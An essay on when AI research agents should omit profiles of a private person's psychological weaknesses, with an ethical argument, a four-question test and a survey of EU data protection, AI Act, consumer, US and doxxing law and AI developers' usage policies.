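The case for leaving a susceptibility profile out of a report has five premises.

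1. People mainly use a susceptibility profile to get its subject to act against her own judgement or interest.
2. An agent that writes one makes this cheaper or more effective.
3. The subject has not agreed to the profile and cannot contest it.
4. The agent usually cannot verify what the requester will do with it.
5. The agent can usually do the rest of the task without it.

So the agent should leave it out by default.

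Another premise of the argument is that nobody should help wrong a third person when they can easily avoid it. "By default" means that the agent leaves the profile out unless the facts of the case make one of the premises false. No premise would justify refusing on its own. For example, newspapers report on wrongdoers without their consent, and an agent can seldom verify why someone wants a stranger's work address, but neither fact is a reason to refuse.

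### Uses that protect the subject

The obvious objection to the first premise is that knowing someone's weaknesses can help protect her. Most documents written to protect someone aren't counterexamples to the premise, because they lack the link.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend considers manipulating her into staying away. If the friend asked an agent what would work on her, the answer would be a complete susceptibility profile. Yet the friend would be helping her keep to her own decision, and most people would forgive the manipulation, even if an honest conversation would have been better. The premise still holds because it concerns the main use of such profiles, but the default needs an exception for uses that serve the person profiled.

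Sellers may claim the same exception, arguing that the bookkeeper might gain from financial advice but be too overwhelmed to ask for it, so a gentle approach could help her. This is sometimes true, and Susser and colleagues offer a way to tell by distinguishing influences that exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making from those that correct for it. A short letter that sets no deadline and invites her to bring a friend to the meeting makes it easier for a tired person to think, while a Sunday call makes it harder. If the adviser's service is good, he can also give her reasons to use it, and her loneliness helps him most when those reasons would not have persuaded her.

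### "The facts are public, and others would do it"

Critics can accept that the use is bad but deny that the agent contributes much to it, because the facts are on public web pages and another system or a human will do the work if one agent declines.

The agent contributes the inference, the link and the labour of producing them for every name on a list. When Paleka and colleagues compared agents with professional investigators, the labour was the expensive part. Other people may be willing to do the same work, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is relevant here, though it concerns a different question about influence. Passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into one another, but a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job off the train as the doors close can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was bound to happen.

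The comparison supports holding the agent's makers responsible for what it writes. It doesn't show that the bookkeeper will be any safer if the agent declines, because a determined fraudster can use a model that has no such rule. The default mainly protects her from people like the marketer, who never set out to profile her and wouldn't look for another tool to do it. They probably far outnumber determined fraudsters, and one developer's default applies to every request of this kind that its agents receive.

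The weak evidence for tailored messages doesn't justify the objection, because it suggests that the profile would be less useful as well as less harmful.

### "She posted it herself"

The bookkeeper let strangers read her note about weekends, but she did not agree to every use of it. One test of whether she could have agreed to a use is whether it would still work if she knew about it. The counsellor's leaflet passes because it includes an explanation of how the counsellor found her. If the adviser began his call by explaining that he had chosen a Sunday because she had told her choir that weekends were hard, she would very likely hang up. He depends on her not knowing about the profile, which also prevents her from contesting it or correcting it if it is wrong.

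Sometimes the subject has agreed to the profiling, as when people ask an agent to list their own weaknesses, perhaps to guard against overspending. The premise that the subject has not agreed does not hold in those cases. But agreeing to one use does not mean agreeing to another. A job applicant who agrees to a check of her qualifications has not agreed to let the employer get advice on how little pay she would accept.

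### Requesters whom someone vouches for

An agent often works for an operator, the business that deploys it and sets its standing instructions. If a bank's fraud department or a licensed investigation firm vouches for its staff, the agent has more information about the purpose of their requests than it would about a stranger's.

If someone vouches for the requester, that is a good reason to trust the requester on some matters. It establishes who is asking and may establish why, but not who will read the report next year or whether someone will steal it. It also doesn't make an unsuitable purpose acceptable, since a marketer whose employer vouches for him still wants to sell something. Vouching helps most when it specifies the task, the readers and how the person being profiled is involved.

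How much uncertainty about a requester's purpose should matter depends on what each side stands to lose. This answers a different objection, that an agent can hardly ever be sure of anyone's purpose and so would have to refuse everything. Suppose 2% of the people who ask how best to approach someone are fraudsters, a profile raises a fraudster's chance of success by five percentage points, and each victim loses $50,000. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured them. Over 1,000 requests, the profiles would cause an expected loss of 20 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $50,000. The 980 honest requesters would have to gain more than about $51 each from the profiles to outweigh that loss.

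Leaving the profile out does less damage overall when *pdL* > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the share of requesters who are dishonest, *d* is how much a profile raises their chance of success, *L* is what a victim loses and *B* is what an honest requester gains from the profile. The agent can therefore leave the profile out without suspecting the person asking. For a work address, *B* is large and *d* is small, so the same reasoning favours helping. The comparison understates the case against profiling, because it counts whatever an honest seller earns from her loneliness as a benefit and ignores every harm except fraud.

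### The cost to journalists and abuse victims

The weakest premise is that the agent can do the rest of the task without the profile, because some users' whole task is to understand a person's weakness. A reporter may ask whether gambling debts explain a councillor's vote for a casino. A woman living with a violent man may need a susceptibility profile of him, covering what sets him off and how to keep him calm until she has left.

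The reporter is investigating the debts, so the agent can report the evidence for them. If he asked what would make a frightened nurse talk to him, the agent could set out the reasons she might have to speak and the protection he could offer her, but not how to exploit her fear. As a result, some true stories may take longer to come out.

The woman has a stronger claim to help than any other requester, but her story is also the one the agent is least able to check. A violent man could tell the same story about her to learn what would bring her back. The agent can still help with whatever is useful to a victim and nearly useless to an abuser, such as signs that violence is getting worse, papers to keep ready and services that can take her in. A domestic abuse service is better placed to advise her on handling the man, because it can question her and judge her case in a way the agent cannot.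 If she is telling the truth and has nobody else to ask, a cautious agent has failed her. The default is justified only if this harm is smaller than the harm of advising abusers.

In most other cases, an omission does less harm if the agent says what it has left out, because an honest requester can then explain why the finding matters and the agent can reconsider.

### The four questions

The premises and their exceptions reduce to four questions an agent can ask about each finding. These questions do not come from any of the works the argument draws on.

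1. Is the subject a private individual who has not agreed?
2. Does the finding concern a weakness rather than the matter under inquiry?
3. Is it tied to making the person act?
4. Does the use fail to serve the subject or a duty the subject could accept?

The agent leaves the finding out if the answer to all four questions is yes. If any answer is a clear no, this test doesn't exclude the finding, though the law or a developer's rules still may.

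The question about making the person act applies to the requester's goal as well as the agent's wording. When a marketer wants a meeting, the agent therefore has to leave out both the link and the inference that she is lonely, along with any fact included only to support that inference. The recruiter also wants her to act, but her experience as a bookkeeper can stay in his report because it isn't a weakness.

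A duty the subject could accept is one she would recognise as fair even when it counts against her, such as the duty to account for her employer's money. An investigator may therefore receive evidence of her debt if it bears on whether she took any of the money, but he shouldn't plan to use the debt to frighten her in an interview.

When the agent cannot tell how the finding will be used, it should assume the answer to the last question is yes. Otherwise any requester could get the finding by not disclosing their purpose.

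The table applies the questions to her grief in the three earlier cases. The fraudster would lie, so the table lists him as the pension administrator he pretends to be.

| Question | Grief counsellor | Life insurer | "Pension administrator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private individual who has not agreed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A weakness rather than the matter under inquiry? | No, grief is what the group is for | Yes | Yes |
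| Tied to making her act? | Yes, to come on Saturday | Yes, to buy a policy | Yes, to reply |
| Fails to serve her or a duty she could accept? | No | Yes | Yes, a real administrator would not need it |
| Result | May stay | Leave out | Leave out |

The agent handles the fraudster correctly without detecting the fraud. A genuine pension administrator needs to know the widow's address and that her husband has died, but doesn't need to know how she is coping. The fraudster still gets the address and can guess that a new widow is grieving, but he doesn't get an account of how her grief shows and what would comfort her, which would have made his call more convincing.

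## What data protection and AI law forbid

The four questions test whether a finding would wrong the person it describes. Whether the finding is legal is a separate matter and depends heavily on where that person lives. If Denise Harrow and the financial advisory firm are both in Ireland, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; Official Journal of the European Union, 2016), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. British law still has nearly the same rules. Firms outside the EU must also follow the GDPR if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor how people behave there.

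### Private use and business use

The GDPR covers nearly everything that software does with information about an identifiable living person, including looking it up, storing it and combining it. It has no general exception for information that is already public. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments of a person are personal data, just as facts are. A note that the bookkeeper is lonely is therefore her personal data, as is her telephone number.

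The household exemption frees people from these rules when they act "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice has interpreted it narrowly. In 2003 it held that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, because anyone on the internet could read her web pages about parish colleagues. The pages mentioned that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. In 2014 the court reached the same conclusion about František Ryneš, a Czech man who had put up a camera after someone broke his windows, because the camera also filmed the public footpath.

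The marketer cannot use the household exemption, because he is doing his job. The bookkeeper's nephew would probably be exempt if he asked an agent which day of the week she would be most likely to lend him money, because he publishes nothing and has no business purpose. The answer would still be a complete susceptibility profile. The company that supplies the agent is not exempt, because the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. The pages that Muse keeps about its users' friends raise the same issue. A friend who objected to her page would have a better case against Meta than against the user.

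### A lawful reason for profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The statement that the bookkeeper is lonely and anxious about money is profiling, but a bare list of facts about her is not, because it does not evaluate her. The evaluation does not have to be linked to anything the requester wants the person to do, so a bank's automated warning that a customer is at risk of fraud is also profiling.

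The GDPR does not ban profiling, but anyone who profiles people must follow its general principles. One is purpose limitation, which requires a firm to collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and not to use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. "Find the best approach to each person on this list" probably does not count as a specified purpose. The marketer's agent also changed its purpose when it went from using the death notice to check the woman's identity to using it to win her over. To judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, a firm must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Checking someone's identity and exploiting her bereavement have almost nothing in common on any of these points.

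Under two other principles, the data in the report must be limited to what the purpose requires, and must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An old note about someone's lonely weekends may meet neither standard.

The marketer also needs one of six legal grounds for processing the data. The bookkeeper has not consented and has no contract with the marketer's firm, so the marketer would have to rely on legitimate interests. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not override it. Under the GDPR's introductory text, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but what people can reasonably expect also carries weight.

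The Court of Justice applied this test in 2024 to the Dutch tennis association, which had sold members' details to two sponsors, one of them a gambling company. The Court accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate, but doubted that the sale was necessary, because the association could have asked its members first. It also pointed to the risk of members developing a gambling problem.

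The three requesters from the earlier example would probably fare differently.

| | Marketer | Recruiter | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Winning clients | Filling a post | Finding out why the wholesaler paid invoices twice |
| What the interest requires | Her contact details, perhaps her plan to sell the house | Her experience and certificate | Who could approve payments, and evidence of debt if something points to her |
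| What she could expect | Letters from estate agents | Approaches from employers | Questions about her work |
| Use of her loneliness | Very likely unlawful | Very likely unlawful | Very likely unlawful |

The bottom row is a prediction, since the Court of Justice has not ruled on a profile of this kind. But a firm would struggle to argue that her interests do not override its own when the finding helps the firm by making her less able to refuse.

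The law gives journalists more leeway. Under the GDPR, member states are to create exemptions for journalism where freedom of expression requires them, and to interpret journalism broadly. The reporter looking into a councillor's gambling debts would rely on these exemptions, which differ from country to country.

### Sensitive facts that someone has to work out

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU decided that this protection extends to data that reveal a sensitive fact only by inference.

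The case came from Lithuania, where the head of a publicly funded body had refused to file a declaration of his private interests. An ethics commission would have put much of the declaration online, including his partner's name. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The judges held that data count as special category if someone can learn the sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". They reasoned that excluding such data would defeat the purpose of the stricter rules. They also noted that combining the details gives a particularly detailed picture of a person's private life, and that publishing them online could expose people to repeated sales approaches or even to crime.

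The ruling matters a great deal for research agents because most of their work is comparison and deduction. It is also hard to apply, and lawyers still disagree about how far it extends. Taken literally, it covers the death notice, because the fact that the bookkeeper had a husband indicates her sexual orientation. It would cover most wedding announcements for the same reason.

Data concerning health include anything that reveals a person's mental health, so an agent that writes "probably depressed" about someone has produced special category data. Grief and loneliness are not illnesses, and "anxious about money" could describe a passing mood or a disorder. Hedging with a word like "probably" does not take a statement out of the category. In 2024 the Court of Justice treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the customers were buying for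 themselves. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that the prohibition on processing special category data applies whether or not the information is correct, so it covers a wrong guess that someone is depressed.

One of the exceptions covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It may cover what she wrote about her weekends, but it hardly covers a conclusion drawn from her writing that she never published. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that this did not allow Facebook to use other information about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to personalise advertisements.

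An agent could still comply with Article 9 by writing "lonely" wherever it might have written "depressed".

### What the adviser has to tell her

When a firm gets personal data from somewhere other than the person herself, Article 14 requires it to tell her who it is, why it has the data and on what legal ground, what kinds of data it holds, where they came from and whether that source was public. It must do this within one month, and no later than the first contact if it wants to use the data to contact her.

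Under this duty, the adviser would have to tell her, during his Sunday call or before it, that his firm holds information about her family circumstances and finances, and that it came from the local paper, her choir's page and a community page. He would not have to explain why he chose a Sunday, but the law would still require much of the openness that would make his approach fail.

There are exceptions. The investigator may withhold the notice if it would seriously impair his inquiry, for instance by prompting someone to destroy invoices. A firm may also omit the notice if informing people would take disproportionate effort, though regulators are reluctant to accept that from companies that collect data on a large scale. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for breaches including its failure to inform people whose photographs it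 had taken from public web pages to build a face-recognition database. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. These duties are hard to enforce against companies with no presence in the EU.

Once the bookkeeper knows about the profiling, she can ask for a copy of her data, which should include the agent's conclusions about her. She can also object, without giving a reason, to direct marketing and any profiling related to it. The firm then has to stop and cannot argue that its interests outweigh hers. The investigator, however, may continue after an objection if he shows compelling grounds or needs the data for a legal claim.

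If the marketer skips the notice, she will not know to use any of these rights.

### Automated decisions and the Dutch warning

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to phone someone is unlikely to qualify, but a decision about their credit might, even if a human formally makes it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By that reasoning, an agent's verdict on a person could count as a decision if the requester simply follows it.

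This is already a practical concern in debt collection. Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reported on 29 October that the Dutch data protection authority had examined a sample of collection agencies. The authority found that they use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for more information about debtors, including bank details, business details and social media activity. It warned of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. Katja Mur, a board member, pointed out that AI can make mistakes and that a collection can have serious consequences for the debtor. The authority wants important decisions to involve an employee who can account for the result.

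A debtor's social media activity may show that she has the money to pay, and also that she is ashamed of her debts and would pay to keep her family from hearing of them. The authority's warning addresses the risk that the software draws false conclusions about people. It would be a different problem if a collector used a correct finding about her shame to pressure her. Having a human in the process would not solve that problem, since the human may be the one applying the pressure.

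### Who is responsible when an agent does the research

An agent has no legal personality, so it cannot break the GDPR. The law assigns responsibility to the controller, who determines the purposes and means of the processing, and the processor, who handles data on the controller's behalf.

The advisory firm is a controller because it set the goal and chose to use an agent, even though nobody there asked for a profile. The ICO likewise holds that organisations remain responsible for what the agents they deploy do with personal data.

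The company that supplies the agent will often be a processor, provided it uses the data only on the firm's documented instructions. If it decides for itself why and how to process the data, for instance by keeping the findings to improve its own products, it becomes a controller, and the bookkeeper can assert her rights against it directly.

Open-ended tasks blur this distinction. European regulators say that only a controller may make certain important decisions, including which data to process and about whom. The marketer supplied the names, but the agent chose the data when it opened the choir's page, following habits its developer had trained into it. One could argue that the developer helped determine the means of processing and is jointly responsible. One could also argue that the firm alone is responsible because it decided to leave the choice to a tool, just as an employer is responsible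 for an assistant it allows to make decisions. Joint responsibility would help the bookkeeper, who could then turn to either company, but it would also make developers answerable for thousands of customers' projects they know little about.

A processor must tell the controller immediately if it believes that an instruction infringes data protection law. This duty resembles partial completion, which means doing the legitimate part of a task and saying what is missing. The drafters had in mind a service company with a legal department, but an agent that tells the marketer "I have left out her family circumstances, because using them this way is probably unlawful" would help its supplier meet that duty.

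### The AI Act's two bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Two of these bans, in force since 2 February 2025, concern influence on people's behaviour.

| | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability |
| Whom the ban protects | Anyone | People vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
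| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something she otherwise would not have | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans apply, even without an intention to do harm, if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour and significant harm is reasonably likely to follow.

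The exploitation ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, although it seems written for susceptibility profiles. The bookkeeper is 58, an age at which people don't generally find decisions harder. She has no known disability, though a lasting depression might count as one. That leaves her social or economic situation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret this phrase as covering mainly stable characteristics, such as poverty, but also some temporary ones, such as unemployment or excessive debt. They exclude "grievances or loneliness" because anyone can experience these, whatever their social or economic position. "Grievances" here probably means grief.

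So the exploitation ban may cover a system that finds people in heavy debt and sells them ruinous loans, but it does not cover one that finds lonely widows and sells them the same loans. This reasoning fits the wording of the Act, which refers to a *specific* situation. But it is a poor account of who is easy to exploit, for the reasons that led Malgieri and Niklas to prefer layers of vulnerability to fixed groups. The bookkeeper's one wage might count as an economic situation, but the drafters were hardly thinking of a woman with a steady job and a house to sell.

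The guidelines add that exploiting loneliness may still fall under the ban on manipulation, which protects everyone. They list personalised messages that draw on a person's data or weaknesses as an example of a manipulative technique. In other respects that ban is harder to apply, because someone would have to show that the technique appreciably impaired the bookkeeper's ability to decide and that she would have decided differently without it. Tailoring messages had little effect on the average participant in most experiments, so a court would need good evidence about her in particular.

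The harm must also be significant. The European Commission recommends judging this by the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the affected people are. Financial and psychological harm both count. Losing the proceeds of a house sale would be significant, but spending an hour with an adviser whose product is sound would not. An €800 fee where others charge €400 probably wouldn't be either, at least for a single client. According to the Act's introductory text, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation.

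The bans may also not cover an agent that only writes a report, because both concern an AI system that uses a technique or exploits a vulnerability. In the marketer's case, the agent describes a weakness and a human exploits it on the telephone. The bans would apply much more clearly if the agent also wrote and sent the messages. A regulator might treat the report and the call as a single use of the system, but the text is unclear on this.

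Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the guidelines do not bind courts, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. A court could therefore reject the Commission's reading and decide that bereavement is a social situation. Until one does, a company that follows that reading faces little risk under the exploitation ban when it profiles grieving people.

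### Consumer law and advertising rules

An older law comes closer to the bookkeeper's case. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from using undue influence on consumers. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The death of a husband clearly qualifies. The trader must also have abused a position of power to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limited the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The directive might therefore prohibit a persistent call but not a gentle one.

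This rule depends on awareness, which an agent's research can create. A salesman who phones a list of strangers does not know which of them are in mourning. Once an agent has told him, he does, and a regulator could use the agent's report to prove it. An honest firm is legally safer if the agent leaves bereavements out of its report.

The newer Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people with special category data. It also prohibits them from showing any advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. The Act regulates platforms, so it would not affect a letter or telephone call from an adviser. It also would not stop a platform from showing the adviser's advertisements to widows, because widowhood is not special category data.

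The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is much stricter. A campaign may use personal data to target an online political advertisement only if it collected the data from the person herself and she gave explicit, separate consent to that use. It may not use special category data to profile people at all. A campaign therefore could not lawfully target these advertisements using a report an agent compiled from public pages, whatever the report contained. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU rather than work under these rules.

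So the law protects the voter far better than the widow, even though personal data added little to political persuasion in experiments. Lawmakers had other reasons to protect voters, such as keeping political argument in the open, where opponents can answer it. But if a developer copied the law's priorities, their agent would refuse to tailor a campaign leaflet and agree to tailor the adviser's call.

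### The United States

If the bookkeeper lived in Ohio, most of these duties would not apply. The United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has passed laws for particular areas, such as medical records, children's data and reports used in lending and hiring. Outside those areas, federal protection comes mainly from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices and has done so against data brokers, among others. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Hidden profiling is hard to avoid, so it would meet that part of the definition, but substantial injury would be harder to show if the profiling led only to a kind telephone call. The FTC can bring a case under this law, but the bookkeeper cannot.

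About twenty states have general privacy laws of their own. California's is the best known, and its definition of personal information describes susceptibility profiles unusually precisely. The definition includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes", among other things. The law also excludes much publicly available information, including what people have made public themselves. These two provisions conflict when an agent draws an inference from public pages. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a business must disclose such inferences on request even if it drew them from public sources.

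California's law generally doesn't cover small firms such as a local financial adviser. It applies to businesses that have revenue above roughly $26 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Some states also regulate data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Vermont passed the first such law in 2018, requiring brokers to register. California has gone furthest, with a website where residents can tell every registered broker to delete their data. Brokers had to start processing those requests in August 2026. Legislators assumed that a firm wanting a list of vulnerable people would have to buy one. A marketer with an AI agent can compile his own, and he isn't a broker under these laws because he doesn't sell it.

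The First Amendment also limits what American lawmakers can forbid. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of individual doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. Drug salespeople had used the records to tailor their visits to each doctor. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down as a restriction on speech. The case concerned marketing to professionals rather than the exploitation of grieving people, so a narrower law protecting vulnerable consumers might survive. But after this decision, a state that bans tailored selling in general risks having the law struck down.

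### Doxxing offences

Several countries have made doxxing a crime, and they define it differently.

| Country | What the offence covers | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, since 2021 | Spreading someone's personal data in a way that is suited and intended to expose them to certain crimes | Two years, or three if the data were not generally accessible |
| Netherlands, since 2024 | Obtaining, spreading or supplying identifying data in order to frighten someone, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work | Two years, or more if the victim belongs to certain professions |
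| Australia, since 2024 | Publishing or distributing someone's personal data online in a way that reasonable people would find menacing or harassing | Six years, or seven if the offender targets a group because of race, religion or similar traits |

German law also covers public data, which makes it a rare example of a criminal law that limits how people may use public facts. The Dutch offence is the most relevant to agents because it includes *obtaining* the data. A man who asks an agent for a former colleague's address so that he can frighten her may commit the offence before he publishes anything.

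None of the three offences covers the marketer, because they all depend on fear, danger or harassment and he wants the bookkeeper to feel comfortable. The offences also depend on what the requester intends or how he uses the data, but the agent usually sees only a request for an address.

### Changes under way in December 2026

EU institutions are negotiating changes to several of these laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal did not change the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation.

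Its most disputed proposal for the GDPR was to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal for a company just because someone else could identify the person. This would change little for research on a named woman, but it could matter for anonymous posts. A firm might collect messages from a forum for widows and argue that they were not personal data because it did not know who wrote them. Lermen and colleagues found that agents can now match forum accounts to real names on a large scale, which would weaken that argument.

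The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the change and agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. However, Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026) reports that the Council's text would favour the companies by treating the use of personal data "in the context of AI" as a legitimate interest. The privacy organisation noyb, which Schrems founded, argues that this would let companies use almost any personal data for any project with an AI component.

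If noyb is right, the marketer would find it easier to justify having an agent research the bookkeeper. But noyb is a campaign group, and White reports that the Council's text also refers to maintaining appropriate safeguards. In late October the European Parliament had yet to agree its own position, after which it must negotiate with the Council. The GDPR's existing rules still applied in early December 2026.

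*AI increases the dangers of phishing and cyberattacks, says Dutch data authority* (NL Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the authority told organisations to act immediately because AI was raising the risk of phishing and cyberattacks. That advice applies to anyone who keeps susceptibility profiles. A firm that holds profiles of what would persuade each of 500 people has to secure them, and the simplest way to avoid that risk is not to create the profiles in the first place.

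### Where an agent's judgement has to go further

An agent told only to follow the law would write some profiles that it has good reason to decline. It could tell a nephew when his aunt is most likely to lend him money, because the household exemption covers him. It could profile a bookkeeper for a small firm in a state without a privacy law. Where the AI Act is the only obstacle, it could exploit people's loneliness as long as this was unlikely to cause significant harm.

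The law permits these things partly for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. Legislators exempted households because they did not want inspectors reading family letters, and California exempted small firms to spare them paperwork. Neither decision implies that exploiting a relative's loneliness is acceptable. An agent can reasonably hold itself to a stricter standard than a state would, because declining to write the nephew's profile only withholds a paragraph, while a state would enforce its rules with inspections and fines.

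An agent may also struggle to follow the law because much of what makes a profile unlawful happens outside the task. Whether the report on the bookkeeper is lawful could depend on whether she consented. A lawful report could become unlawful a month later if the firm failed to send her a notice. The agent may not know which country she lives in, whether the user is at work or at home, or what product he intends to sell.

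An agent can find out some of this by asking. It can also make compliance easier, for example by recording the source and date of each fact, which the firm needs for its notice to the bookkeeper. But even a careful agent can miss other breaches. If the bookkeeper wrote to the advisory firm in March telling it to stop marketing to her, an agent that opens the wholesaler's staff page in June is helping to break the law as soon as it does so. The agent can know this only if the firm has kept her letter and given it access.

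## Developers' rules for agents, and how often agents refuse

AI developers can forbid things the law permits. For instance, a developer can train its models not to tell a nephew when his aunt is most likely to lend him money, and can do so for every country at once. Developers publish usage policies, which bind the people who use a model, and behaviour documents, which describe how the model should respond.

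Developers enforce usage policies mainly by looking for breaches and closing accounts. This can stop a fraudster who sends hundreds of requests, but it does little about the marketer who asked how best to approach Denise Harrow, because he never asked for a profile and won't know he has one until he reads it. Only the agent can prevent the profile from being written, so the behaviour documents matter more in his case.

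### Rules for the people who use agents

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to the company's models, including people who use Claude through another firm's product. The marketer would have to follow it even if he used a sales tool that never mentioned Anthropic.

Anthropic's page about agents gives examples of what the policy prohibits. Users may not use agents to compile profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, to monitor what individuals do online without notice or consent, or to carry out mass surveillance across websites in order to contact or target people. The page never mentions psychological weakness, but it covers the profile of the bookkeeper because widowhood and a single wage are personal circumstances.

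The page lists kinds of fact but not what the requester wants to do with them, so it is very broad. Read literally, it could stop a recruiter's agent from noting that a candidate needs part-time hours because she looks after her father. Much depends on how the words "based on" are interpreted. Mentioning a circumstance because the job has to fit around it is different from building a profile on it, but the page doesn't make that distinction. Anthropic presents the list as illustrations, so users and agents have to work out the boundary themselves.

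Anthropic used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content, but it narrowed the ban after users said it also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. Since September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the policy has prohibited only political uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that target voters. Under the same update, Anthropic's extra safeguards for legal, financial and employment uses, such as human oversight and telling people that an AI is involved, apply only when the model's output goes to consumers. They would apply to an agent writing to the bookkeeper about her savings, but probably not to one writing about her for the adviser.

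OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, come closer to explicitly covering susceptibility profiles. They prohibit using its services to exploit people's vulnerabilities, or to profile people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Neither ban is limited to politics. Google's generative AI prohibited use policy, revised in December 2024, bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent and using personal data without "legally-required consent". The rule on personal data gives little protection where the law exempts the requester from needing consent.

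### Rules for the models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of instructions to the company's models, with sample requests and good and bad answers. OpenAI ranks the instructions, and neither business customers nor users can override those at the highest level, called root. The rules on privacy and political manipulation are root rules.

These rules appear in the 27 October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI updated in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, requests that rest on false premises, and clarity about what a model can do. None concerns privacy or targeted persuasion, so the rules have probably stayed the same.

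Under OpenAI's privacy rule, a model must refuse to give out private or sensitive details about a person, even if anyone could find them on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model should give a user the office number of the mayor of Toronto but not her personal mobile number. OpenAI leaves the model to decide whether a detail such as a remark on a choir's page is sensitive.

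The sample request most similar to a susceptibility profile appears under the rule on political manipulation. A user asks for a letter that exploits his neighbour John's insecurities to turn John against the current mayor. The model should decline to do this and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. The rule would not apply if the user wanted John to sell him a strip of garden. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI commits to preventing "targeted or scaled" manipulation in general, but it does so in an overview written mainly for human readers. The rule has the same gap as European law, which protects people more strictly from political targeting than from commercial targeting.

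In another example, about consent, a 41-year-old father of two says he is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants the model to give him information on topics he cares about and general arguments for the other side, without tailoring the persuasion to him. If the model did tailor it, anyone could get a manipulative message by pretending to be its target. Someone could get a susceptibility profile the same way, by describing another person's weaknesses as their own. But people who ask about their own overspending or loneliness often need a personal answer, so a ban on tailored answers would harm them more than it would harm the undecided voter.

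Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. It prohibits Claude from influencing people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and not only in politics. But this limit concerns Claude's own attempts to persuade. When a user asks for help manipulating somebody else, Claude has to weigh benefits against harms, with privacy as one of the values at stake. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. For the marketer's request, that means weighing the benefit to many ordinary salespeople against the harm a few fraudsters could do.

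| Document | What it restricts | Mention of psychological weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's page on agents | Profiles based on sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances | None |
| Askell and Carlsmith's constitution | Claude's own attempts to influence people | Claude must not exploit it |
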